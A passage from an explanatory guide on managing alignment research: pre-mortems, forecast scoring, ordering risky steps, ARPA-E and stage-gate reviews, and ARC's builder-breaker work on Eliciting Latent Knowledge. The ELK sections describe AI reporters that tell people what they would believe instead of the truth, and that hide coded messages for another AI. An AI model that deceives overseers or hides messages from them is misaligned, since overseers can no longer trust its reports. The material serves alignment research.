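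Annie Duke, who recommends kill criteria, also criticizes pre-mortems. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports four studies with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. Depending on the study and the group, they explained an imagined failure, explained an imagined success, gave reasons for an outcome that could go either way, or did no exercise. Imagining failure lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it also led people to put more of the blame on things they could not control, such as luck or the weather. It did not affect whether they took action to improve their results, for example by doing more research or changing a prediction.

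These participants were individuals with personal goals, and a team that reads its reasons aloud may be more honest about its own part in the failure. An outside cause can also be a valid reason. If lying leaves no common trace in a model's activations, the probe project will fail however well the team works, and a kill criterion should cover that possibility. A reason like "the funder lost interest" is much less useful. The leader could ask everyone to include at least one failure that began with a decision by the team.

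Even supporters of pre-mortems don't expect them to stop projects. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), guessed that people who run a pre-mortem on a plan they are about to adopt will probably improve it but usually won't abandon it. Koller and Lovallo place the exercise after the decision to go ahead and say its purpose is to reduce risks, not to reopen that decision. So a team that already doubts whether its project is worth starting should settle that question separately.

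Using a pre-mortem to write kill criteria avoids this limit, because the decision to stop comes later and depends on evidence. None of these studies tests that use. They did not follow multi-year research, compare teams' lists of possible failures with what later caused their projects to fail, or measure whether a pre-mortem made anyone quit a failing project sooner.

### Use by alignment researchers

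Alignment researchers are most likely to know the version called Murphyjitsu, named after Murphy's law, which the Center for Applied Rationality, a US non-profit, teaches in its reasoning workshops. One person makes a concrete plan, imagines that it has failed, and notes the first cause that comes to mind. They add a remedy, imagine failure again, and ask how surprised they would be, repeating these steps until failure really would surprise them.

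Murphyjitsu has the researcher keep revising a plan until its failure would be surprising. This rule suits tasks that ought to work, such as finishing a probe's training data by month four, but not the project as a whole. If similar projects succeed a fifth of the time, an honest researcher should never be surprised by failure, however many remedies the plan contains. The 1989 and 2010 experiments usually cited as evidence for Murphyjitsu did not test this repeated check for surprise.

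An alignment team could also ask a language model for failure stories. The model's list could add a few ideas to the team's own, but the team should not assume that it covers what will matter. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) had models repeatedly forecast 59 basketball games and 15 other events, recorded the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed, and asked models to name those questions in advance. The predictions matched the real disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have, even for the basketball games, where the model had read the same scouting reports that the forecasts used. For one game it named free throws, while the forecasts differed over matters such as how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier match. The study did not test pre-mortems, and small models produced many of the forecasts.

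Published pre-mortems of alignment agendas are hard to find, but teams may still hold them, since there are reasons to keep them private. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council about pre-mortems in government, warn that a leak could undermine support for a strategy and that participants might use the exercise to weaken a plan until it has little risk and little upside. They held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record.

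A research team that follows their example can't learn whether it worried about the right things. The probe team could instead give its list to the funder in month one, on the understanding that nobody will publish it before the project ends. In month eighteen, reviewers could compare the list with what went wrong.

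## Predicting results and testing the weakest step first

The pre-mortem gives the probe team a list of possible failures, but not how likely each one is. The team can start to find out by forecasting its own results. Before each experiment, every researcher writes down a possible result and its probability, and afterwards the team scores the forecasts. Without a written record, researchers can easily convince themselves that they expected a bad result all along.

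Like a kill criterion, a forecast needs an exact measure and threshold. For example, a researcher might predict that the probe will catch at least 70% of lies on the unseen topic while flagging at most 1% of honest answers.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives every outcome the correct probability of 0% or 100% scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

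Suppose the team makes four forecasts in month four, before running any of the experiments. All four forecasts assume a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | (*p* − *o*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe catches at least 90% of lies on familiar topics | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| On those topics it catches more lies than the simpler method | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| It catches at least 70% of lies on an unseen topic | 80% | No | 0.64 |
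| The same recipe catches at least 70% of lies on a second model | 80% | No | 0.64 |

The squares add up to 1.38, so the Brier score is 0.345. The team would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

The Brier score discourages people from hedging or otherwise misreporting their probabilities, because an honest answer gets the best (lowest) score on average. A researcher who believes an event is 80% likely expects a score of 0.16 if she says 80%, about 0.18 if she says 95%, and 0.20 if she says 60%.

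But she can still improve her average by forecasting things that are nearly certain, such as whether the code will run. Checking her calibration (how well her stated probabilities match how often the events occur) won't reveal this. If half of all experiments succeed, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which experiments will succeed. The outside researcher who applies the kill criteria should therefore choose the questions.

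### What a run of misses shows

A single miss means little, since one in five forecasts made with 80% confidence should fail. The two misses in the table are more worrying because both experiments depended on the agenda's central claim that lying leaves a common trace, while the two successful forecasts didn't.

Suppose the team had given that claim an 80% chance of being true. It expected each of the two transfer experiments to succeed 90% of the time if the claim was true and 40% of the time if it was false. That is where its forecasts came from: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. By Bayes' rule, one failure lowers the probability of the claim to

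(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 40%.

After the other failure it is 10%. This calculation assumes that the experiments don't share some other flaw, such as badly labelled data.

The first failure should also have changed the team's next forecast. With the claim 40% likely to be true, the chance that the recipe works on a second model falls from 80% to 60%. If a team keeps forecasting 80% after each failure, its funder can see from the log that the team isn't learning from its results.

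Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, describes making this mistake in an essay on research strategy. He spent months trying different approaches to a problem before he noticed that they were all failing for the same reason. He could have noticed this within a couple of weeks from the data he had by then.

A surprise can also be a discovery, and a team that treats every surprise as bad news would miss the most interesting results. One way to tell whether a surprise is a discovery is to check whether the researchers' explanation for it improves their next forecasts. Kumar's explanation for a fragile lie probe held up, because more varied training data fixed the probe. If the probe team has a similar explanation for its own failures, it should forecast the effect of fixing the supposed cause. If those forecasts are wrong too, the explanation was probably an excuse.

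### Choosing what to test first

Most people start a project with the parts they know how to do. Steinhardt used to do this too, and would then reach the hard part, find a fundamental obstacle and have to scrap the whole plan. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) recommends starting with whichever step gives the most information per unit of time.

Suppose the probe project has two steps. Step A is building software that lets auditors run a probe on a developer's model. It takes one month and has an 80% chance of working. Step B is collecting a set of statements that the team can be confident are lies. It takes two months and has a 30% chance of working. The project fails if either step fails, and the team learns whether a step has worked only at the end of that step.

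If the team does B first, it spends two months on B and has a 30% chance of needing another month for A, so the expected time is 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.3 months. If it does A first, the expected time is 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 months. The chance that both steps work is 24% in either order. Starting with B saves an average of 0.3 months, or 1.5 person-months for five people, because the team spends less time on the project if it fails.

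The general rule is to divide each step's chance of failure by the time it takes, and start with the step that has the highest ratio. Here the ratio is 0.2 per month for A and 0.35 for B. Sorting by this ratio gives the best order for any number of independent steps, because swapping two neighbouring steps doesn't change the expected time spent on the others. This makes it unnecessary to compare every possible order, which Steinhardt thought the approach would require with more than two steps.

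Steinhardt also gives a method for steps whose failure can become apparent partway through. Each step has a failure rate of −ln(*p*)/*t*, where *p* is its chance of success and *t* is the time it takes, and the step with the highest rate goes first. The rates are about 0.22 per month for A and 0.60 for B. The two methods can disagree, as they do in his example of a half-hour task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance. The order hardly matters there, because the expected times under the first method differ by only six minutes.

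The probabilities are guesses, but they don't have to be precise. In the probe example, starting with B is better as long as its chance of success is below 60%.

The team can often do better by testing only part of a step. Before spending two months on a set of reliable lies, it could examine fifty candidates by hand in a few days. Steinhardt also recommends measuring a ceiling, which means temporarily replacing a difficult component with a version that uses information the real one won't have. The probe team could train a probe directly on labelled answers from the "unseen" topic. If that probe catches only 75% of lies, one trained on other topics is very unlikely to reach 95%.

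One failed attempt rules out only one version of an idea, so Steinhardt asks why the attempt failed before abandoning the approach. He wants a solid argument that the approach can't work rather than a feeling of discouragement.

The evidence for his method is mostly his own experience. After more than a year of little progress, he adopted it and finished a project every four months on average. He made other changes at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the method.

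### How well researchers foresee results

Both the ordering rule and the forecasts are more useful if researchers can predict results at least roughly. Most of the evidence comes from social science. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academic experts how much effort people would put into an online task under 15 different incentives. The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the real results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of five experts was much better than relying on one. The probe team's five researchers should therefore forecast separately and average their forecasts.

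Experts with more citations or higher academic rank did not forecast more accurately than other experts, and PhD students did at least as well as the experts. So there is little reason to give the team leader's forecast extra weight.

A larger body of evidence comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of studies before their results are known and now lists 150 studies. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed its first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was informative but overestimated effect sizes, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt suggest shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before, which requires a team to keep a record of past forecasts and results.

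*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists showed the same optimism and predicted no better than simple rules and models. A research team could record a crude forecast, such as "the new method will do no better than the old one", alongside its members' predictions and check whether theirs are more accurate.

These forecasters were mostly predicting other people's studies. A team knows more about its own work, but it also has more reason to hope for a good result. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested this with software developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers complete 246 real tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools on each one.

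The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Even after finishing, they thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts were further off, with 34 in economics predicting an average reduction of 39% and 54 in machine learning predicting 38%. The researchers had offered to pay these experts for accuracy, but admit that their payment rule didn't always reward an honest answer. According to Fortune, the result also surprised Becker and Rush.

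Yet the developers, though wrong about the tool, were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. A research team could likewise predict the details of its experiments well while being wrong about the idea behind them. A good overall Brier score is therefore only weak evidence that the idea is right, and forecasts that depend on the central claim should be scored separately.

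The trial tested early-2025 tools, and the forecasts might have been more accurate a year later. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that newer tools reduced task times by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Neither estimate clearly rules out zero effect. Many developers refused to work without AI or held back tasks on which they expected it to help most, so METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the real benefit is probably larger.

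People may learn from misses like these. When METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI tools increased the value of their work, its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects this is because they had the earlier gap between belief and measurement in mind.

### Forecasts by language models

AI research may be even harder to predict. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed people and models descriptions of two research ideas and asked which had done better in published tests. For 45 pairs of ideas about language models, a majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards, raised accuracy to just 60%.

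The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It was right on 29 pairs (64.4%), compared with the experts' 22, but the sample was small and a larger comparison might produce a different gap. The system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which the experts did not attempt, and 63.6% on unpublished ideas. Models without this training, all from 2025 or earlier, did no better than chance.

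*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 experimental records and finds that models predicted the effects of new changes better when they had lessons from earlier experiments, including some from other projects. Providing these lessons could help more than switching to a different model. A team could therefore use its log of results both to score its own forecasts and to get better ones from a model.

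Models are also becoming good at choosing experiments, the skill Steinhardt's rule is meant to improve. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had experts and models propose experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a separate AI model ran the experiments. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, although the estimate is uncertain and the true advantage could be small. The tasks had clear scores and quick feedback, unlike work on a lie detector with doubtful labels.

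### Use in alignment research, and the cost

Few alignment teams seem to publish forecasts of their own experiments. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), small groups that included the researcher running the experiment predicted the results of six AI safety experiments. Leading AI models also made predictions, and both were often wrong. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes predicting the results of tests on AI models before running them, to check how well people understand those models. Neither source tested whether teams that forecast their results abandon failing agendas sooner.

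Forecasting doesn't take long. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study spent about nine minutes on each prediction, including writing a reason. At that pace, five researchers could forecast 40 experiments in about 30 hours of combined work. If that is too much, the team can forecast only the experiments that bear on a kill criterion.

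## Reviewing progress at fixed points and deciding whether to continue

By the end of month six, the probe team has test scores and a log of forecasts, and the funder must decide whether to pay for another 30 person-months. A kill criterion may settle the decision, but often it won't, for example because the score is just above the pass mark or because another group published a better probe in month five, which no criterion covered. At a go/no-go review, the funder considers everything it now knows and decides whether the next stage is worth its cost.

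### What happens at a gate

The best-known procedure comes from product development. In *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System*, Robert Cooper divides a project into stages and puts a gate before each one. He cites industry studies in which about 75% of US product developers used some form of the system.

According to the Stage-Gate website, the team first summarizes what it learned in the last stage for the gatekeepers, who make the decision. The gatekeepers judge the project on six criteria: strategic fit, advantage over competing products, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, fit with the company's strengths, and financial reward relative to risk. They then choose go, kill, hold or recycle. Stage-Gate also treats each gate as a decision about resources, so the gatekeepers should commit money and staff at the meeting to any project that passes.

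Some of these criteria don't suit research. *Managing Technology Development Projects* says companies mismanage basic research by using the wrong process or inappropriate financial criteria. Instead of the questions about the market and competing products, the probe team could ask whether auditors would use the detector and whether it beats the simpler method.

The outside researcher who applies the team's kill criteria could also be its gatekeeper. Before the month-six review, the team sends her its results on one unseen model and two unseen topics, the simpler method's results on the same data, the forecast log, and a plan for months seven to twelve. If she chooses "go", the funder releases the next 30 person-months. If she chooses "kill", work on the general detector ends and the team takes the next step it agreed on in advance. "Hold" pauses the project until something outside the team's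 control happens, such as a developer granting access to a model. "Recycle" means the team repeats part of the stage, perhaps because many of its labels were unreliable.

Holding and recycling are sometimes right, but they let everyone put off an unpleasant decision. The funder could allow one repeat with its own deadline and budget, after which the only choices are go and kill.

Public funders use similar reviews. The US Department of Energy's geothermal office negotiates review dates as part of each award and may renegotiate or cancel a project that misses its goals, as described in the department's *Ongoing Project and Portfolio Assessments*. Another of the department's offices, which funds large clean energy demonstrations, added independent assessments at key points to reduce organisational bias, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

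### ARPA-E's quarterly ratings

ARPA-E, the US energy agency modelled on DARPA, has let researchers study its internal records, so we know more about its reviews than about most other reviews. Its programme directors are technical experts on three-year terms who design a programme, recommend which projects to fund and then manage those projects.

They start with numerical targets. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) describes a 2010 programme on electric-vehicle batteries that aimed for a cost of at most $250 per kilowatt-hour, when typical systems cost $800 to $1,200. The programme also set targets for energy per kilogram and per litre, and divided $35 million among ten teams.

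Each team agrees on milestones with its director, then submits a report and meets with the director every quarter. The director rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major go/no-go milestones and may not recover. In the National Academies' analysis of the agency's first six years, 55% of the quarterly ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. The table gives the chance of each rating in the following quarter.

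| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A red project rarely turns green at once, but many recover gradually. If a project's prospects depended only on its current rating, then of the projects rated red today, 26% would be red a year later, 46% yellow and 28% green. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the table has no column for termination, so projects that directors ended presumably drop out of it. A project that has been red for a year also probably has worse prospects than one that turned red last month.

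A rating can also improve because the milestones have changed. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17% had such changes in at least a quarter of their reviews. The share of projects with any milestone change is probably higher, because the agency's database doesn't separately record changes to a milestone's target or date. When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out why, and may then lower the milestone's target, postpone the milestone or drop it. The director may also make later milestones harder if a team meets the earlier ones too easily.

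The funder's representative has to agree to each milestone change, and changes can go in either direction, so this differs from the moving of thresholds that makes kill criteria useless. The changes still make the ratings hard to interpret. The National Academies report found correlations between milestone changes and ratings but could not establish whether the changes caused the better ratings. To find out, the agency would have to record systematically why each milestone changed. The probe team's gatekeeper could write down the reason for each change in a sentence or two and keep the original target beside the new one.

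A second National Academies review recommends that ARPA-E better communicate the lessons of projects that missed their milestones, according to Lowry's (2026) summary, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*.

### Adjusting projects more often than ending them

The first review counted 25 early terminations, but the total number of projects is unclear. The National Academies report describes them as 25 of 440 "completed projects". But elsewhere it says that only 234 of the 471 projects started had ended by December 2015, so the 440 probably include projects that were still running.

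On that reading, directors had terminated about 6% of the larger group, or about 11% of the finished projects if all 25 were among the 234. The 6% probably underestimates the share they would eventually stop, because some running projects could still fail a review. The 11% is probably too high, because terminated projects finish sooner, so they are overrepresented among early finishers. *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* (Kramer, 2014) reports an earlier count close to the lower figure. The acting director said the agency had terminated 18 of 362 funded projects, or 5%, while many others had altered their objectives.

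Either way, termination is unusual for an agency that deliberately takes risks. Directors more often adjust a project. On average, budgets grew by $0.2 million from an award of $2.3 million, and projects ran half a year longer than planned. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, also found that expansions were more common than cuts. They found that well-rated projects were likely to get bigger budgets and that projects missing major milestones were far more likely to end early. All four researchers took part in the National Academies review, two as committee members and two as consultants, so their paper isn't an independent check.

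*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes these choices as real options to abandon, shrink or extend a project. It finds that changes were more sensitive to poor than to strong performance. An extension isn't always a reward, since a team that has fallen behind may need more time.

They also compared projects that lost time or money with projects that ended up a similar size. The reduced projects were less likely to produce short-term research outputs, as we would expect if active management worked as intended and directors cut the weaker projects. But the cut itself could explain part of the difference, because a team that planned for three years and had to finish in two may produce less than a team that planned for two years from the start.

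A new decision-maker helped in Boulding, Morgan and Staelin's experiment, and ARPA-E's records provide further evidence on whether this works. Because the agency's directors serve short terms, 70% of projects changed director at least once. The National Academies report found no relationship between a change of director and early termination or the project's final rating, after allowing for type of organisation, award size and planned length. But only 25 projects were terminated, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. The probe team still has reason to use an outside gatekeeper, but it shouldn't expect that alone to solve the problem.

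### Why rating and stopping need different schedules

Frequent reviews catch trouble sooner, but they also give a sound project more chances to fail a review through bad luck. Suppose a sound project has a 10% chance of a bad quarter, perhaps because a dataset arrives late. If one bad quarter is enough to end it, five quarterly reviews will stop 41% of sound projects (1 − 0.9⁵), while two will stop 19%.

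Requiring two bad quarters in a row would reduce the loss over five reviews to about 4%, but only if bad quarters are independent. ARPA-E's ratings suggest that they aren't, because two-thirds of red quarters are followed by another. A missed milestone stays missed until the team reaches it or the director changes it, so the second red rating may add no new information.

ARPA-E has no rule that two consecutive red quarters end a project. The National Academies report gives the example of a lead researcher who falls ill for a few months, and says that some projects with consecutive red ratings recovered and ran to their planned end. A funder that wants a second piece of evidence before stopping should ask for a different test, because if the probe fails on one unseen model due to bad labels, retesting it with the same labels will probably give the same result.

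The probe team could discuss progress with its gatekeeper every month but wait until months six and twelve to decide whether to stop. A kill criterion with its own date, such as the month-three check on labels, would still apply.

### What drug companies learned about early tests

Drug companies have an unusually strong reason to stop early, because most candidates fail and late trials cost far more than early ones. In 2001, Eli Lilly created Chorus, a separate unit that only tests whether a candidate is worth developing. Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008) describes two of its cases, which illustrate the two ways a stopping rule can fail.

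The first drug, X32, was for psychosis. After three years, brain scans showed that very little of it reached the central nervous system, probably too little to work. The development team kept going, arguing that tiny amounts might be enough. Two years later Lilly gave X32 to Chorus, which took seven months to show in small trials that it had no therapeutic benefit.

Lilly had abandoned the second drug, 4AB, before clinical testing because similar molecules affected vision. Chorus found a new biological marker to measure whether 4AB worked and ran several small trials, which showed no visual problems and a likely benefit. When the article appeared, 4AB was in larger trials with encouraging preliminary results.

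Cheap, decisive experiments corrected both errors. Chorus also tries to keep its staff from becoming attached to a drug. Each person works on several candidates at once, and nobody follows a drug into later development. The unit has 24 staff and sends most of its work to outside companies and advisers, which brings in people with less of a stake in a particular result.

Harvard Business Review reports that Chorus worked at almost twice the usual speed and for less than a third of the usual cost. But by the end of 2007 it had finished assessing only seven molecules, recommending four and rejecting three, and it was not yet known whether any of the four could succeed on the market. Lilly may also have sent Chorus molecules that differed from its others, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

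The same article describes a case in which scheduled reviews were not enough. A global chemicals company was continuing bad projects and dropping good ones too early, so it introduced staged decisions, rigorous reviews and strict timelines. The failure rate did not improve, because skilled champions always found the numbers they needed to win support. The company then recruited people who enjoyed finding out the truth for the early stage and people who enjoyed pushing a product to success for the late stage, and productivity rose. This is a single case without a comparison group, but it fits the laboratory finding that better information helps little when a project's supporters interpret it.

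A separate early stage isn't always worthwhile. Harvard Business Review suggests it should cost a fiftieth to a fifth as much per project as the late stage. Between 20% and 40% of projects should pass the early stage, and 70% to 90% of those should then succeed. Where success is likely from the start, as with many consumer products, the extra stage may only cause delay.

The probe project's month-six gate doesn't meet the first condition. By then the team has used 30 person-months and has 60 left, so the early stage takes half as much work as the rest. A gate at month three would come after 15 person-months with 75 left, which is one-fifth. The team already plans to check its labels that month, so it would make sense to hold a full review then.

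Meeting the last condition would be much harder. In the earlier example, a project that passed its midterm still had only a 40% chance of success. An early gate for research can remove projects with an obvious flaw, but it probably can't ensure that most of the remaining projects will succeed, so later reviews are still needed.

*Torching the Haystack* (2013) makes the general argument for early stopping mathematically. In its Quick-Kill model of drug development, removing failing or marginal drugs quickly frees money and staff for better ones, which shortens the expected time to market, lowers expected costs and raises productivity. The model uses cost and risk data from drug companies, but it doesn't test whether companies that adopted the policy did better. The benefit depends on the early tests being accurate. Lilly dropped 4AB early because of evidence from similar molecules, and would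 have lost a promising drug if Chorus had not re-examined it.

### When researchers need room to fail

Manso's argument for tolerating early failure, raised earlier as an objection to strict stopping rules, is about how people behave when they expect a review. A researcher who thinks one bad quarter will end her funding may choose work that is sure to produce something by the next review. All of her projects might then pass, and the funder would never learn which ambitious projects she decided not to propose.

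The best-known evidence for giving researchers freedom comes from biomedicine. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity, funds "people, not projects" and lets its scientists choose and change their research directions. Azoulay and colleagues summarise a 2011 study in which these scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whom the National Institutes of Health funded to pursue aims defined in advance.

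HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, so some of the difference may come from its skill at spotting talent. High-impact papers are also a reasonable measure of success for biology in general, but the probe team might publish many of them and never build a detector an auditor could use.

Azoulay and colleagues argue that ARPA agencies get some of the same benefit by giving programme directors, rather than researchers, the freedom to explore. A director can choose an unusual problem and back several risky attempts at it, knowing that she can stop the failing ones early. This may explain why ARPA-E can fund controversial proposals. Goldstein and Kearney found that about half of its projects would not have been funded if the agency had simply ranked proposals by reviewers' scores. These projects performed as well as the others on short-term measures, although such measures can't show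 whether any of them will transform energy technology.

The same review can therefore be reasonable for a funder supporting ten different lie-detector projects and too harsh for a team whose whole agenda depends on one. The funder can end one project and keep exploring with the other nine. If the single team stops, nobody may try the idea again for years, so its gatekeeper should ask for stronger evidence or a second kind of test before stopping the work.

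DARPA has tried both approaches. According to Azoulay and colleagues, it concentrated on backing the right people in the 1960s and 1990s, but emphasised milestones and go/no-go reviews under George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether from 2001 to 2008. Under Tether, missing a go/no-go milestone ended the project. DARPA's priorities changed along with its management, so it is hard to credit either approach with the agency's successes.

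The ARPA approach also needs measurable goals. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that it suits the BRAIN Initiative, a US programme to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, because there is no practical way to quantify how well scientists understand the brain. An alignment agenda that aims to "understand how models think" has the same problem. It could still set gates for projects with measurable results, such as the probe, but passing them would not show progress towards the wider aim.

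PMI's *The Practice of Project Management in Product Development* found that companies apply stage-gate reviews broadly, and that only a few manage exploratory projects differently from projects that improve something familiar. Companies also rarely use methods designed for uncertainty, such as learning by trial and error.

A funder that is strict about ending projects can still be generous to the people who took the risk. Suppose it promises the probe team three months' pay if the outside researcher ends the project at month six. That would use at most 15 of the 60 person-months that stopping saves. The researchers could spend the time writing up the result and planning their next project, and they would have less reason to hide bad news or to choose a safer project in the first place.

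## Searching for counterexamples to an alignment proposal

Researchers can find some flaws in a proposal with pen and paper, before they have the results that a go/no-go review needs. In the builder-breaker method, one side proposes a way of aligning an AI system and the other describes a case in which it would fail. One person can play both sides, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano often does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he founded, used the method in 2021 on a problem very similar to the probe team's.

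### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes a given sequence of actions. The AI then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate best. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video.

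Some plans would put a fake diamond on the pedestal or make the camera show a false picture, and the video would look perfect. But to predict that video, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the camera would be wrong. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the AI to tell people what it knows in such cases.

The researchers add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They want a "direct translator", which puts the information in those calculations into human terms, but they might get a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers match whenever people can see what happened, and differ when the video is misleading.

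The probe team has the same problem. Someone had to identify each lie in its training data, so its probe might learn to detect only the lies that people can spot.

### Five proposals and five counterexamples

To break a proposal, the breaker describes a situation and a bad reporter that training could produce in it. The reporter's answer must be clearly wrong, and the AI must understand the question and know the right answer. The builder can reply that the situation is contradictory, or that training would produce the good reporter. If neither reply works, the builder needs a new proposal.

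The builder starts by training the reporter on easy questions, where people are sure of the answer, and hopes that it will stay honest on hard ones. The breaker points out that a human simulator would also get every easy question right, so the training doesn't favour the translator over the simulator.

Next, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the data with what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits one that the observers don't think of, so a reporter that imitates them gets the answer wrong. The breaker responds with a better simulator that checks all hundred. This simulator answers perfectly in training but misses an attack that uses physics no human understands.

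The builder therefore gives people AI assistants that teach them new science. The breaker replies that an AI that predicts well may take far less computing to train than one that can also explain its predictions. ARC wants a solution that needs only slightly more computing than the original AI, so people could reach that limit while the AI still knew something they didn't.

Since better data hasn't solved the problem, the builder tries penalising complicated reporters. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator only has to find where the predictor stores a few facts. But the predictor, unlike the model of human reasoning, can grow without limit. If it describes the world atom by atom, using that description to count the people in a room could be more complicated than imitating a person.

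Finally, the builder penalises reporters that rely on the last steps of the predictor's calculation. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated that a robber takes the diamond, whereas a simulator needs the finished video. The breaker imagines a careful robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then calculate that people will believe the diamond is safe before it calculates whether he will take it, so a reporter that says what people will believe can answer sooner than an honest one.

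None of the report's proposals survived, but the researchers thought they were making progress. Several ideas could handle the simplest version of the human simulator, and the researchers were no longer sure that the problem had any fundamental difficulty. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists at perhaps 50% and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### Why a plausible story is enough

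Christiano and colleagues reject a method if the breaker can describe one possible case in which it fails. The breaker doesn't have to show that the case is likely, and the case can involve an AI much simpler than a real one. They fear that a method could work on human-level AI but stop working soon afterwards, when it would be too late to develop another. Today's models may also be too weak for the problem to appear in experiments.

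The standard makes research faster too. ARC says it can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to build and test one.

A failure story has to be possible, and either side can ask for more detail. In one of Christiano's own failure stories, an AI simulated the world in complete physical detail. This turned out to be impossible because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it. He then found a more modest version of the story that still worked.

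This standard can reject methods that would work on every AI anyone actually builds. ARC accepts this, and expects that a practical attempt at ELK would use many of the ideas it had found counterexamples to. A team should therefore record what each counterexample rules out, because showing that a method can't be guaranteed to work is a much weaker result than showing that it doesn't work.

The probe team promised a detector for existing models, so it should treat a plausible story about how the probe could fail as a reason to run an experiment. If someone suggests that the probe detects only lies that people can spot, the team can collect false answers that fooled one group of labellers but can be proved false from other records. If the probe catches a far smaller share of these than of the lies people spotted, the story is right.

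### The ELK prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to take the builder's role. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a proposal that survived every counterexample ARC had listed. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break. Entrants could also win money for new counterexamples. If ARC published a counterexample during the contest, later entries had to survive it too.

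The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first assessed the 30 proposals it had received by mid-January and gave a total of $70,000 to eight people, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. In total, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, but nobody won the top prize.

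The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and the entries resembled one another more than it had expected. So the prize produced fewer new ideas than 197 entries might suggest. ARC had also said beforehand that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and the prize may have done better at that.

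The winning ideas had survived all the listed counterexamples, but ARC published a new counterexample to each main family of them along with the results. The most common winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by hiding messages for the second AI in its choice of words, and ARC gave only honourable mentions to entries with this flaw. Better versions limited the possible answers and checked them for consistency. ARC's counterexample to these was a reporter that hides its messages in details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

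ARC noted that this counterexample needed an additional pessimistic assumption about the world, whereas hiding messages in wording is almost always possible. The better versions were therefore progress even though they failed, which a count of broken proposals would not show.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) kept working on the problem after the contest. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach to the same diamond example.

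### How a counterexample changed debate

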